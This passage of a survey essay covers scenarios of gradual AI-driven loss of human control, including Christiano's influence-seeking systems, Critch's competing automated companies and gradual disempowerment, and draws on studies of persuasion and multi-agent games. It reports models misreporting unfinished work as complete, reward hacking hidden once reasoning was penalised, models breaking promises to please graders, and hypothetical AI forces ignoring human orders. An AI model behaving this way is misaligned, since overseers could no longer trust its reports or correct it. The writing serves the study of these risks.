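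These problems are familiar, and people usually respond by improving the measure or banning the worst abuses. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a time. Eventually the economy becomes too complex for people to see what needs fixing without help, so they hand that job to AI as well. They then have to train those AIs on some measurable sign of success. For example, an AI auditor trained on its readers' approval may become better at writing reassuring audits. By this stage, a large reform would also have to overcome millions of systems whose simple goals it would set back.

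People might never all agree that things had gone wrong. Many would sense it and vote for change without knowing what to change. A country that sharply slowed AI would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Intellectuals would argue in good faith about whether the purposes AI systems served were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

That last doubt is a serious objection to calling the outcome a catastrophe, since people might be rich and mostly content. Christiano answers that human values would have become one weak force among many shaping the long-term future. Bales calls this loss disenfranchisement.

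### When more effort makes things worse

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out mathematically when pursuing an incomplete goal backfires. Their example is a system that recommends content to a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the site's true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the paper represents by capping the sum of the four numbers' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort and expense, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers tell the system to maximise only the sum of revenue and engagement.

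Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 2, diversity and well-being each start at 6, and none of the four can fall below zero.

| How hard the system optimises | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| A little | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Moderately | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Hard | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
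| Very hard | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| As hard as possible | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Until the proxy reaches 10, every gain in the proxy also raises true value, so a designer who checked would conclude that the proxy works. The system first uses up spare attention, then trades some diversity and well-being, which are plentiful, for scarce revenue and engagement. Beyond 10, the same kind of trade lowers true value, though a designer who watched only the proxy would still see improvement. In the last step, a 1% gain in the proxy lowers the site's true value by about 12%.

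Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general result covers a world with any number of qualities that people care about, where the agent's goal mentions only some of them. It rests on these assumptions:

- People's utility *U* is continuous and rises with every quality.
- Resources are limited. A state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and also rises with every quality.
- The proxy is continuous, rises with every quality it mentions and never changes, and the agent pushes it as high as it can go.
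- For every level *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*.

Under these assumptions, optimising the proxy will eventually push utility to or below any given level, however low, if a quality the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient, because without it there is at least one proxy that an agent could optimise to the limit while utility kept returning to a tolerable level.

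In the website example, the damage stops at 14.14 because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. The theorem's much worse conclusion holds only if something people value can fall very far. The variety of videos on a website probably can't fall that far, but a society's safety or ability to govern itself might.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the loss. One way is to make the agent leave every unmentioned quality unchanged, though it is hard to protect many things that nobody has written down. Another is to keep updating the proxy to cover what people currently care about most. This works if the agent doesn't waste resources, doesn't stop people from changing its goal, and doesn't alter the world faster than they can react. The theorem therefore suggests that the repairs Christiano expects people to make can work, but might fail if AI systems change the world too quickly.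 Whether they will is an empirical question, so the theorem does not prove that Christiano's scenario will happen.

### Persuading and informing

Christiano's first example contrasted persuading someone with helping them figure out what is true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues in experiments with 76,977 participants. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. A developer who selected models for persuasiveness alone would therefore tend to get less truthful ones.

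A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, and 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament. It beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate study, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

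The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods, and their sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with the share of false claims. Some models were still more accurate than the human persuaders, so a persuasive system need not be misleading.

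AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Most of this influence faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

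These participants had agreed to a conversation designed to change their minds, which few people do in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, then divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

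Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical yes-or-no vote, these shifts come to about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and 21 points. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, 40% of the covert group never encountered a mention of basic income. That can't fully explain the difference, because if the entire effect fell on the other 60%, it would still be only about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks seem to persuade people only weakly, even when they read them.

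This is good evidence against the fear that a company could easily and quietly steer its users' politics. Velez and colleagues add that a company wanting a large effect would have to persuade openly, which regulators could police more easily and customers might resent. The experiment is weaker evidence against Christiano's mechanism, because the chatbot followed one covert strategy throughout, while Christiano worries about systems that try many and keep whatever raises the score.

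### Looking successful

AI developers have the same problem with their own products. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes what happened when one researcher gave long, difficult tasks to AI models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often skipped the hardest parts, presented the rest as a finished job and played down the problems. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. The essay calls this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mainly to training that rewards work for looking good when its quality is hard to check.

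Having a second AI review the work helped only partly. The reviewer wrongly concluded from some write-ups that a task was complete, occasionally even when it had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. This is a small example of the automated repair that Christiano expected to fail.

The essay is one person's account of unusually demanding work with models that have since been replaced. It doesn't attribute the behaviour to hidden goals or deliberate sabotage. It gives a 70% chance that the problem will shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but considers it very likely to persist on tasks where human experts disagree and no program can check the answer. If both forecasts are right, developers will fix the faults they can measure and leave many of those they can't, much as Christiano predicted.

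A small training run at Google, which was not part of any released model, provides a more controlled example. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the intended task. In this run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

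If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the silence. Mentions of hacks had been a useful proxy for hacking until training penalised them. Dragan and Popa (2026) give this episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

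### Systems that seek influence

Christiano also worries that training could produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Training searches through a vast number of ways of thinking and keeps those that perform well. A system that sought influence and understood its situation would perform well, because people would then use it more widely and trust it more. As with Bostrom's treacherous turn, people could not tell such a system from a safe one by its good results alone.

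Christiano did not know how often influence-seeking would arise. One reason for concern was that many different goals lead to it, while the intended goal is a narrow target. This is a counting argument and has the weaknesses of such arguments. One reason for reassurance was that training changes a system gradually, so the system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano concluded that influence-seeking would very plausibly arise by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would arise almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

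Researchers have begun to measure this kind of selection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics to predict which behaviours become more common during reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned more reward. For each batch of attempts, the predicted gain in a behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, is

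Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far above average those attempts score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. A behaviour that appears in 40% of attempts with an advantage of 0.1 therefore gets the same push as one that appears in 4% with an advantage of 1. The report's developers found that starting frequency and advantage together predicted the course of training better than starting frequency alone. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, presents a related framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common.

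If influence-seeking scores exactly as well as honest work, Ā in the formula is zero, so training neither removes nor spreads the behaviour. For influence-seeking to take over, as Christiano's argument requires, it would have to appear at least occasionally and score better than honest work, for instance by exploiting mistakes in the grading.

One experiment suggests that models can become more attentive to the grader during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task over honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both copies coding tasks that could be completed only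 by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it had learned that honesty was rewarded. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

A model that tries to please its grader may lose its reason to behave well when nobody is grading, even if it isn't seeking influence. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model can score as highly as one that does what its developers intend. More training of the same kind might therefore fail to remove the tendency. The run left out safety training, so its results show what training for ability alone can do but are weak evidence of how a finished product behaves.

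Training can also spread good behaviour. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved a model's behaviour on tests outside its training. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but found much weaker effects on others, perhaps because the replication's training data was not good enough or the newer models had less room to improve. These results are a reason to doubt that influence-seeking must win, though developers can't yet rely on training to spread good behaviour.

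### A failure that nobody can reverse

Christiano thinks influence-seeking systems would be hard to remove once they exist. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Whoever polices these systems has to understand more than the systems do. When people no longer can, other AI systems must do the policing, and those may seek influence too.

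For a long time the influence-seekers would be useful. They would earn money for their owners and give sensible advice so that people kept asking for it. Now and then one would fail visibly. For example, an automated company might disappear with its customers' money. People would understand the danger in general terms but not know how large it was, and prevention would be expensive. If they dealt promptly with every small failure, they might never see one large enough to justify spending the money on prevention.

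The danger becomes critical once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate, because they could gain more by controlling what came after such a failure. Christiano expects the collapse to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, the disruption would put others in conditions unlike those they were trained for, and they would fail too. Societies have recovered from many disasters, but this one would leave behind capable systems that people could not get rid of. People could also lose control without visible destruction, for example if military leaders gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

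In a comment on the essay, AI risk researcher Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's gentle phrasing misleads readers about the role of military force. He argued that any effective army would be largely robotic by the time of such a failure, so people who lost control of AI could not defeat that army even if they united. Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to the sudden collapse, but did not consider them a short-term concern in the slower decline, where the only problem is badly specified goals.

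Shulman's point makes the scenario more specific and more frightening. A phrase such as "going out with a whimper" might lead a reader to imagine that people could take back control whenever they chose to. Perhaps they could while soldiers and police are still mostly human. Whether the decline becomes permanent may therefore depend more on who or what controls the weapons than on how many offices and factories use AI.

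### How plausible researchers found it

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the answers of 75 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, out of 135 asked in August 2020. Each had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among several explanations. These included a single superintelligence of Bostrom's kind, each of Christiano's two failures, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The respondents did not clearly favour any one scenario.

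The answers don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because the question assumed that one had happened. The respondents also worked on these risks professionally, so their answers can't be taken as the views of AI researchers in general. Clarke and colleagues warned that the scenarios overlapped and that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". Christiano's two scenarios are especially hard to separate, because he saw no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that was never pursuing the proxy. Still, the replies show that by 2020 many specialists no longer thought of AI catastrophe mainly as one machine seizing the world. They answered two years before ChatGPT was released, so they had almost none of today's evidence about how training shapes a model's behaviour.

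## Critch's scenario: competition among automated companies

In Christiano's account, things go wrong because people reward AI systems for the wrong thing. In a similar story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, the main cause is competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes companies that automate because their rivals do, until humanity dies out without any single person, company or machine having caused it. Critch called the network of automated companies the "production web".

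### The production web

The story begins with AI that can use language and plan. Software firms turn it into management assistants, which analyze a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff and settle quarrels. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so they automate too, and some replace their chief executive with software.

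Automated companies negotiate and deliver faster than companies run by people, and they begin to trade mainly with each other. The first of these companies are in materials, property, construction and utilities. Manufacturers that can build almost anything with robots then join them, and together the companies can supply all of each other's needs. One company develops software that does engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years nearly all the human workers have left, with generous retirement packages.

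Customers have little to complain about because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the companies' own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. It is hard to bring a case in court because the main test in competition law is whether consumers benefit. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later gave such cases their own category, "diffusion of responsibility", in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale harms from AI. They chose the name because many people create the technology and no one is uniquely accountable for it.

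People eventually agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then they rely on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to please anyone, so less and less of what they make reaches people. Farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run low, because the machines don't need them.

### The same ending with different actors

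Critch then told variants of the story, all of which end with the same shortages. In one, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, the banks adapt by automating, money stays traceable, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how the spending benefits society. Some countries relax these rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax theirs or fall behind. When frightened citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

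Critch calls what they have in common a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a process among many agents that tends towards the same result even when something disturbs it, and no matter which agents carry out the steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade that friend alone.

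War can work the same way. Critch imagines two countries that each promise to annihilate the other if they detect an attack, and then a detector gives a false alarm. It makes little difference whether software or officers under standing orders launch the missiles. Better detectors would reduce the danger, but part of it comes from the policy of answering one threat with another.

In the production web, competitive pressure keeps automation on course. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, which corrects departures from a set course, as a thermostat does when a room cools. A company that is slow to automate loses customers to its competitors. Suppose one of 100 equally large companies refuses to automate and loses a tenth of its remaining customers to the others every year. After 20 years it has kept 12% of its original customers. The other 99 have each grown by less than 1%, and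 the economy is almost exactly as automated as it would have been if the company had automated too.

This is why fixing one company or one AI may not be enough. Critch wanted developers to build AI systems that strongly prefer not to displace people, and also wanted societies to reduce the pressure to produce and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Competition can also be useful. Critch approved of a proposal to have private regulators compete to find good rules for AI, but considered the race between AI developers harmful.

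Bostrom had already warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unchecked competition among future minds might eliminate everything that makes life worth living, because enjoyment takes time that a rival can spend working. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the source of the electric-shock dystopia, Scott Alexander asked who keeps a system going if everyone hates it. His answer was "Moloch", a demon who stands for the incentives. Two years later he used the phrase "ascended economy" for a closed network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard their values. Critch added the point that roles are interchangeable, which matters for policy because a rule aimed at one kind of actor may simply lead another kind to take over its role.

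### Would loyal AI prevent it?

The main objection came from Christiano, in the discussion under Critch's post. A company whose AI really serves its shareholders could automate every job, join the network and invest as shrewdly as any rival. The only difference is that it would eventually pass the proceeds to its owners. Christiano could not see why such a company would lose, or why its AI would let the shareholders suffocate when it could buy them oxygen. On this view, the AI in Critch's companies fails to do what their owners want, so the story depends on failed alignment as well as competition.

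A company that looks after people grows more slowly, because it can't reinvest what its owners consume. Christiano thought the difference too small to matter. Suppose companies on average reinvest 99% of their income and a more generous one reinvests 95%. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the generous company's share of it would have fallen by about half. If a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of income it reinvests, its share of the economy falls by just under a third, and it ends up about 6,900 times as rich as when it started.

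Carl Shulman added that governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together had about two-fifths of the world economy, by Shulman's figures, and a larger share of the AI and computing industries. A handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than the survival of their leaders. They would only need AI advisers honest enough to warn them. Shulman acknowledged that this might change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

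Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it has understood what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will fit their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and competition law makes that harder. Each AI is loyal enough for its owners to keep using it, while the economy as a whole drifts away from what people want. To show how small misalignments can compound, Critch pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

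That arithmetic assumes that small errors accumulate uncorrected, which is the point in dispute. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its board happy while moving further and further from what the board wants is a standard example of misalignment. The outcome therefore depends largely on how much work the meetings take. If they take a few people a day or two, a company can hold them and still compete. If checking an AI takes nearly as much work as building it did, companies will be under pressure to skip the checking.

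Christiano also asked why production-minded companies would cooperate with each other better than companies that care about people do. An American manufacturer that gave its discoveries to Chinese rivals would lose money. Critch suggested that two highly automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less when both would gain. Companies with loyal AI could make the same bargain, so Christiano's argument is stronger.

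Loyalty to shareholders would still not protect a shared resource. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can earn an extra $10 million by using a process that does $50 million of damage, spread evenly over the owners of all 1,000. A company's own shareholders bear only $50,000 of that damage, so a loyal AI recommends the process. If every company follows that advice, each company's owners gain $10 million but lose $50 million from the combined damage. The skippers in the bay had the same problem, and more obedient boats would not have helped them. An AI that understands the problem and can negotiate an enforceable limit might help. Shulman expected governments to do roughly this with their advisers.

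Competition alone could do serious damage even with loyal AI, but extinction seems to require both alignment and cooperation to fail. Suppose alignment has a 40% chance of failing, and that if it does, cooperation has a 50% chance of failing too. The chance of extinction is then 20%, and halving either figure reduces it to 10%. Slower competition might help more by lowering both figures, because companies would also have more time to check their AI. If it cut them to 30% and 25%, the chance of extinction would be 7.5%.

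Critch and Shulman still disagreed about how large the danger was. Critch thought there was at least a 10% chance that, this century, rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until people died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Shulman thought reasonably honest and loyal AI would remove most of the risk.

### AI agents with something to share

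Researchers can at least test whether AI agents look after a resource they all depend on. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit, so the group can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. The researchers tested 15 models on this game and two equivalent ones, about a pasture and a polluted river, with each run lasting up to 12 simulated months.

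Most models destroyed the resource every time, often in the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved it in 53.3% of runs, but in only 33.3% when a greedy newcomer joined the group. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%, and they also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. These models are long out of date, but the problem has not disappeared in newer ones.

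*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity running. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve, and the researchers varied how fast it could refill. When it could replace 11 or more a round, all three models tested kept it healthy. When it could replace at most 9.17, agents using little reasoning emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and nearly all the resulting shortages came in the second half of the game. The agents could have avoided these shortages by using less power or putting more into the reserve.

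The researchers calculated that even purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they gave enough weight to later rounds, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The agents behaved like impatient users, though the experiment can't distinguish impatience from poor planning or a failure to coordinate. More reasoning greatly helped one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but not the other two. The agents also couldn't communicate, which ruled out the remedy that had worked in GovSim.

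In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had eight models play a version of the fishing game in which agents could make laws by writing rules as short computer programs, testing them and voting on them. The rules could limit catches, fine offenders or expel a member. With plenty of fish, 75% of groups (30 of 40) lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving when agents could make laws, compared with 52.5% (21 of 40) when they could not. That difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, lawmaking made almost no difference, with one success in 40 runs against none.

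When resources were scarce, agents often proposed laws that would have saved most of the group by expelling someone, then voted those laws down. When Rehm put one such law to voters repeatedly, 8% approved if a preview named the agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% approved if the removal would happen only in a later crisis. A common fund of 100 units worked better than expulsion, raising the success rate to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. This suggests that Critch's boards would reach an agreement more easily if there were money to compensate whoever loses by it.

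Other games support Critch's emphasis on the rules of interaction. *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models consistently betray each other in one-off dilemmas where both would gain from cooperating. Binding contracts and trusted mediators restored cooperation most effectively. Repeated play was much less effective when partners kept changing, as they do in a large market.

But outcomes also depend on which AI systems are involved, which counts against the idea that roles are interchangeable. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played games that included the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that three patient AI sellers pushed prices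 36% above the competitive level, but five managed only 3%, and mixing different kinds of algorithm ended the collusion. These results are some evidence that the members of a production web would not cooperate smoothly.

### When success decides who survives

Differences between models might not last if users abandon the ones that earn less. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this part of Critch's argument. Three models wrote strategies for simple games, with instructions either to be selfish or to serve the group. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of whoever was earning more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up poorer.

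One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player can keep one unit or put it into a fund, which doubles it and divides the result equally among all players. A contributor gets back half a unit for each unit given in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. In both groups, everyone would still end up with twice as much if all contributed. But a selfish player always earns more than a generous one in the same group, so users who copy high earners will copy the selfish players.

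El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens to honesty when training rewards winning. They took two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had them write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories. Another model played an audience of 20 different people, who chose between two versions of each message and explained why. El and Zou trained the writers on the winning versions, and in their stronger method also on the audience's reasons. A third model then checked new messages for false or misleading claims. These are the results for the stronger method:

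| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The gains carried over to real people, at least in sales, where human judges preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. The effect on honesty was less consistent. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by life story, misleading sales pitches still increased, but false claims in election messages did not change on average.

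The table also suggests that dishonesty was mostly a by-product. Llama's win rate in sales rose by about 6 percentage points, while its rate of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points, so the extra falsehoods can explain very little of its success. A company that filtered them out might keep nearly all the extra sales. This is better news than the paper's title suggests, because competition is most dangerous when a company has to be dishonest to survive. But the filter would still cost something, and a company that isn't harmed by the falsehoods has little reason to pay for it.

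### From a game to an economy

Real economies have many ways of protecting shared resources that these games leave out. Owners can sue a polluter, insurers can refuse cover, and a government can close a fishery, so the games may overstate the risk of ruin. They may also understate it, because a fisherman in GovSim learns each month exactly what everyone caught, while a real company can hide its pollution for years and lobby against the rules.

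Critch's control loop also requires the winners to grow, but an agent that overfishes in GovSim can't use its profits to buy the other boats, and the users in Willis and colleagues' study copy success without accumulating capital. None of the games includes shareholders who could dismiss an automated manager, or people who would go hungry if the agents stopped trading with them. We can't learn from them whether a company with loyal AI would lose to its rivals, the main point on which Critch and Christiano disagreed. A larger simulation could include companies that reinvest their profits and differ in how closely people supervise them, but its result would depend on how much time and business the researchers assumed a company loses through supervision. Real companies could measure this by recording their losses when a person has to approve what their AI decides.

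## Gradual disempowerment: societies that no longer need people

Competition pushes governments as well as companies to automate, and AI is also moving into art, news and friendship. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of all these parts of society even if AI improves slowly, never plots against anyone and does what each user asks. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without people's work and thought, and AI could end that dependence.

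The argument makes six claims:

1. Large systems such as governments and markets broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
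5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of alignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people would probably become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Much of the case rests on implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on them. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever gone without it. A king who doesn't care about his subjects still needs them to bring in the harvest and fight his wars, so he can't let them all starve. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes in history depended on people. This dependence left people some influence and eventually brought down regimes that failed to meet basic needs. They don't claim that today's institutions are just.

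### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and for more than a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers, whose wages pay for much of this spending. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for their own benefit, and because the buyer has earned money by working too. If AI does the work instead, most of the money will no longer go to workers unless governments redistribute it on an unprecedented scale. With less to spend, people would have less say over what the economy produces.

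Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could also do the work that people would move into. A company can copy an AI system immediately, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll taxes and meet safety standards for human staff, but have few such obligations for AI. Once people expect a profession to disappear, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

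In a simplified model inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in the transition to an automated economy, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Good wages during the transition would therefore be poor evidence that people's position is secure.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. Rising prices can turn the first into the second. Suppose people's income doubles while the whole economy grows a hundredfold. They can buy twice as much of anything whose price has stayed the same, but their share of all spending has fallen from 100% to 2%. If data centres and automated factories then bid up the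 price of land and energy to five times its old level, people's doubled income buys only 40% as much land or energy as it did before. Films and conversation might be almost free by then, but food would be harder to afford because growing it takes land.

Relative disempowerment, which resembles what Bales calls disenfranchisement, need not leave anyone poor, so it is debatable whether it alone would be a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct most of its civilisation's resources towards goals it had chosen.

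### Culture

Ideas, customs and works of art compete for attention. Some spread because they are useful, like recipes, while others, like conspiracy theories, spread by exploiting people's fears. Until now, every idea has needed people to hold it and pass it on, so an idea that ruined its community usually disappeared with it. This limited how harmful a lasting culture could be.

AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, and increasingly they read what other AI systems have written. An idea might then spread because AI systems reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines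 of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

People would also have reasons to welcome AI into their private lives. An AI companion can offer endless patience at any hour, which few friends can. Societies took years to learn to recognise spam and online propaganda, and they might have much less time to learn about AI systems that charm or deceive them.

Human culture could flourish and still lose relative influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. The loss could also be absolute. People could become unable to understand most of the culture around them, or machines could sustain an ideology hostile to people.

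This is the most speculative part of the argument. Sydney did little damage, and developers now usually adjust their products to keep it from returning. Velez and colleagues also found that eight weeks of covert argument barely changed opinions, although a companion that someone has confided in for years might have more influence.

### States and their revenue

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their people. A ruler who wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police, who can refuse orders. AI could provide the revenue, do the paperwork and replace many of the police.

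A government whose revenue comes from taxes on wages has financial reasons to listen to workers. The table shows how those reasons might change in an imaginary country where AI doubles the government's revenue but most wages disappear.

| Per year, in billions of dollars | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 80 | 10 |
| Taxes on AI profits | 0 | 170 |
| Other taxes | 20 | 20 |
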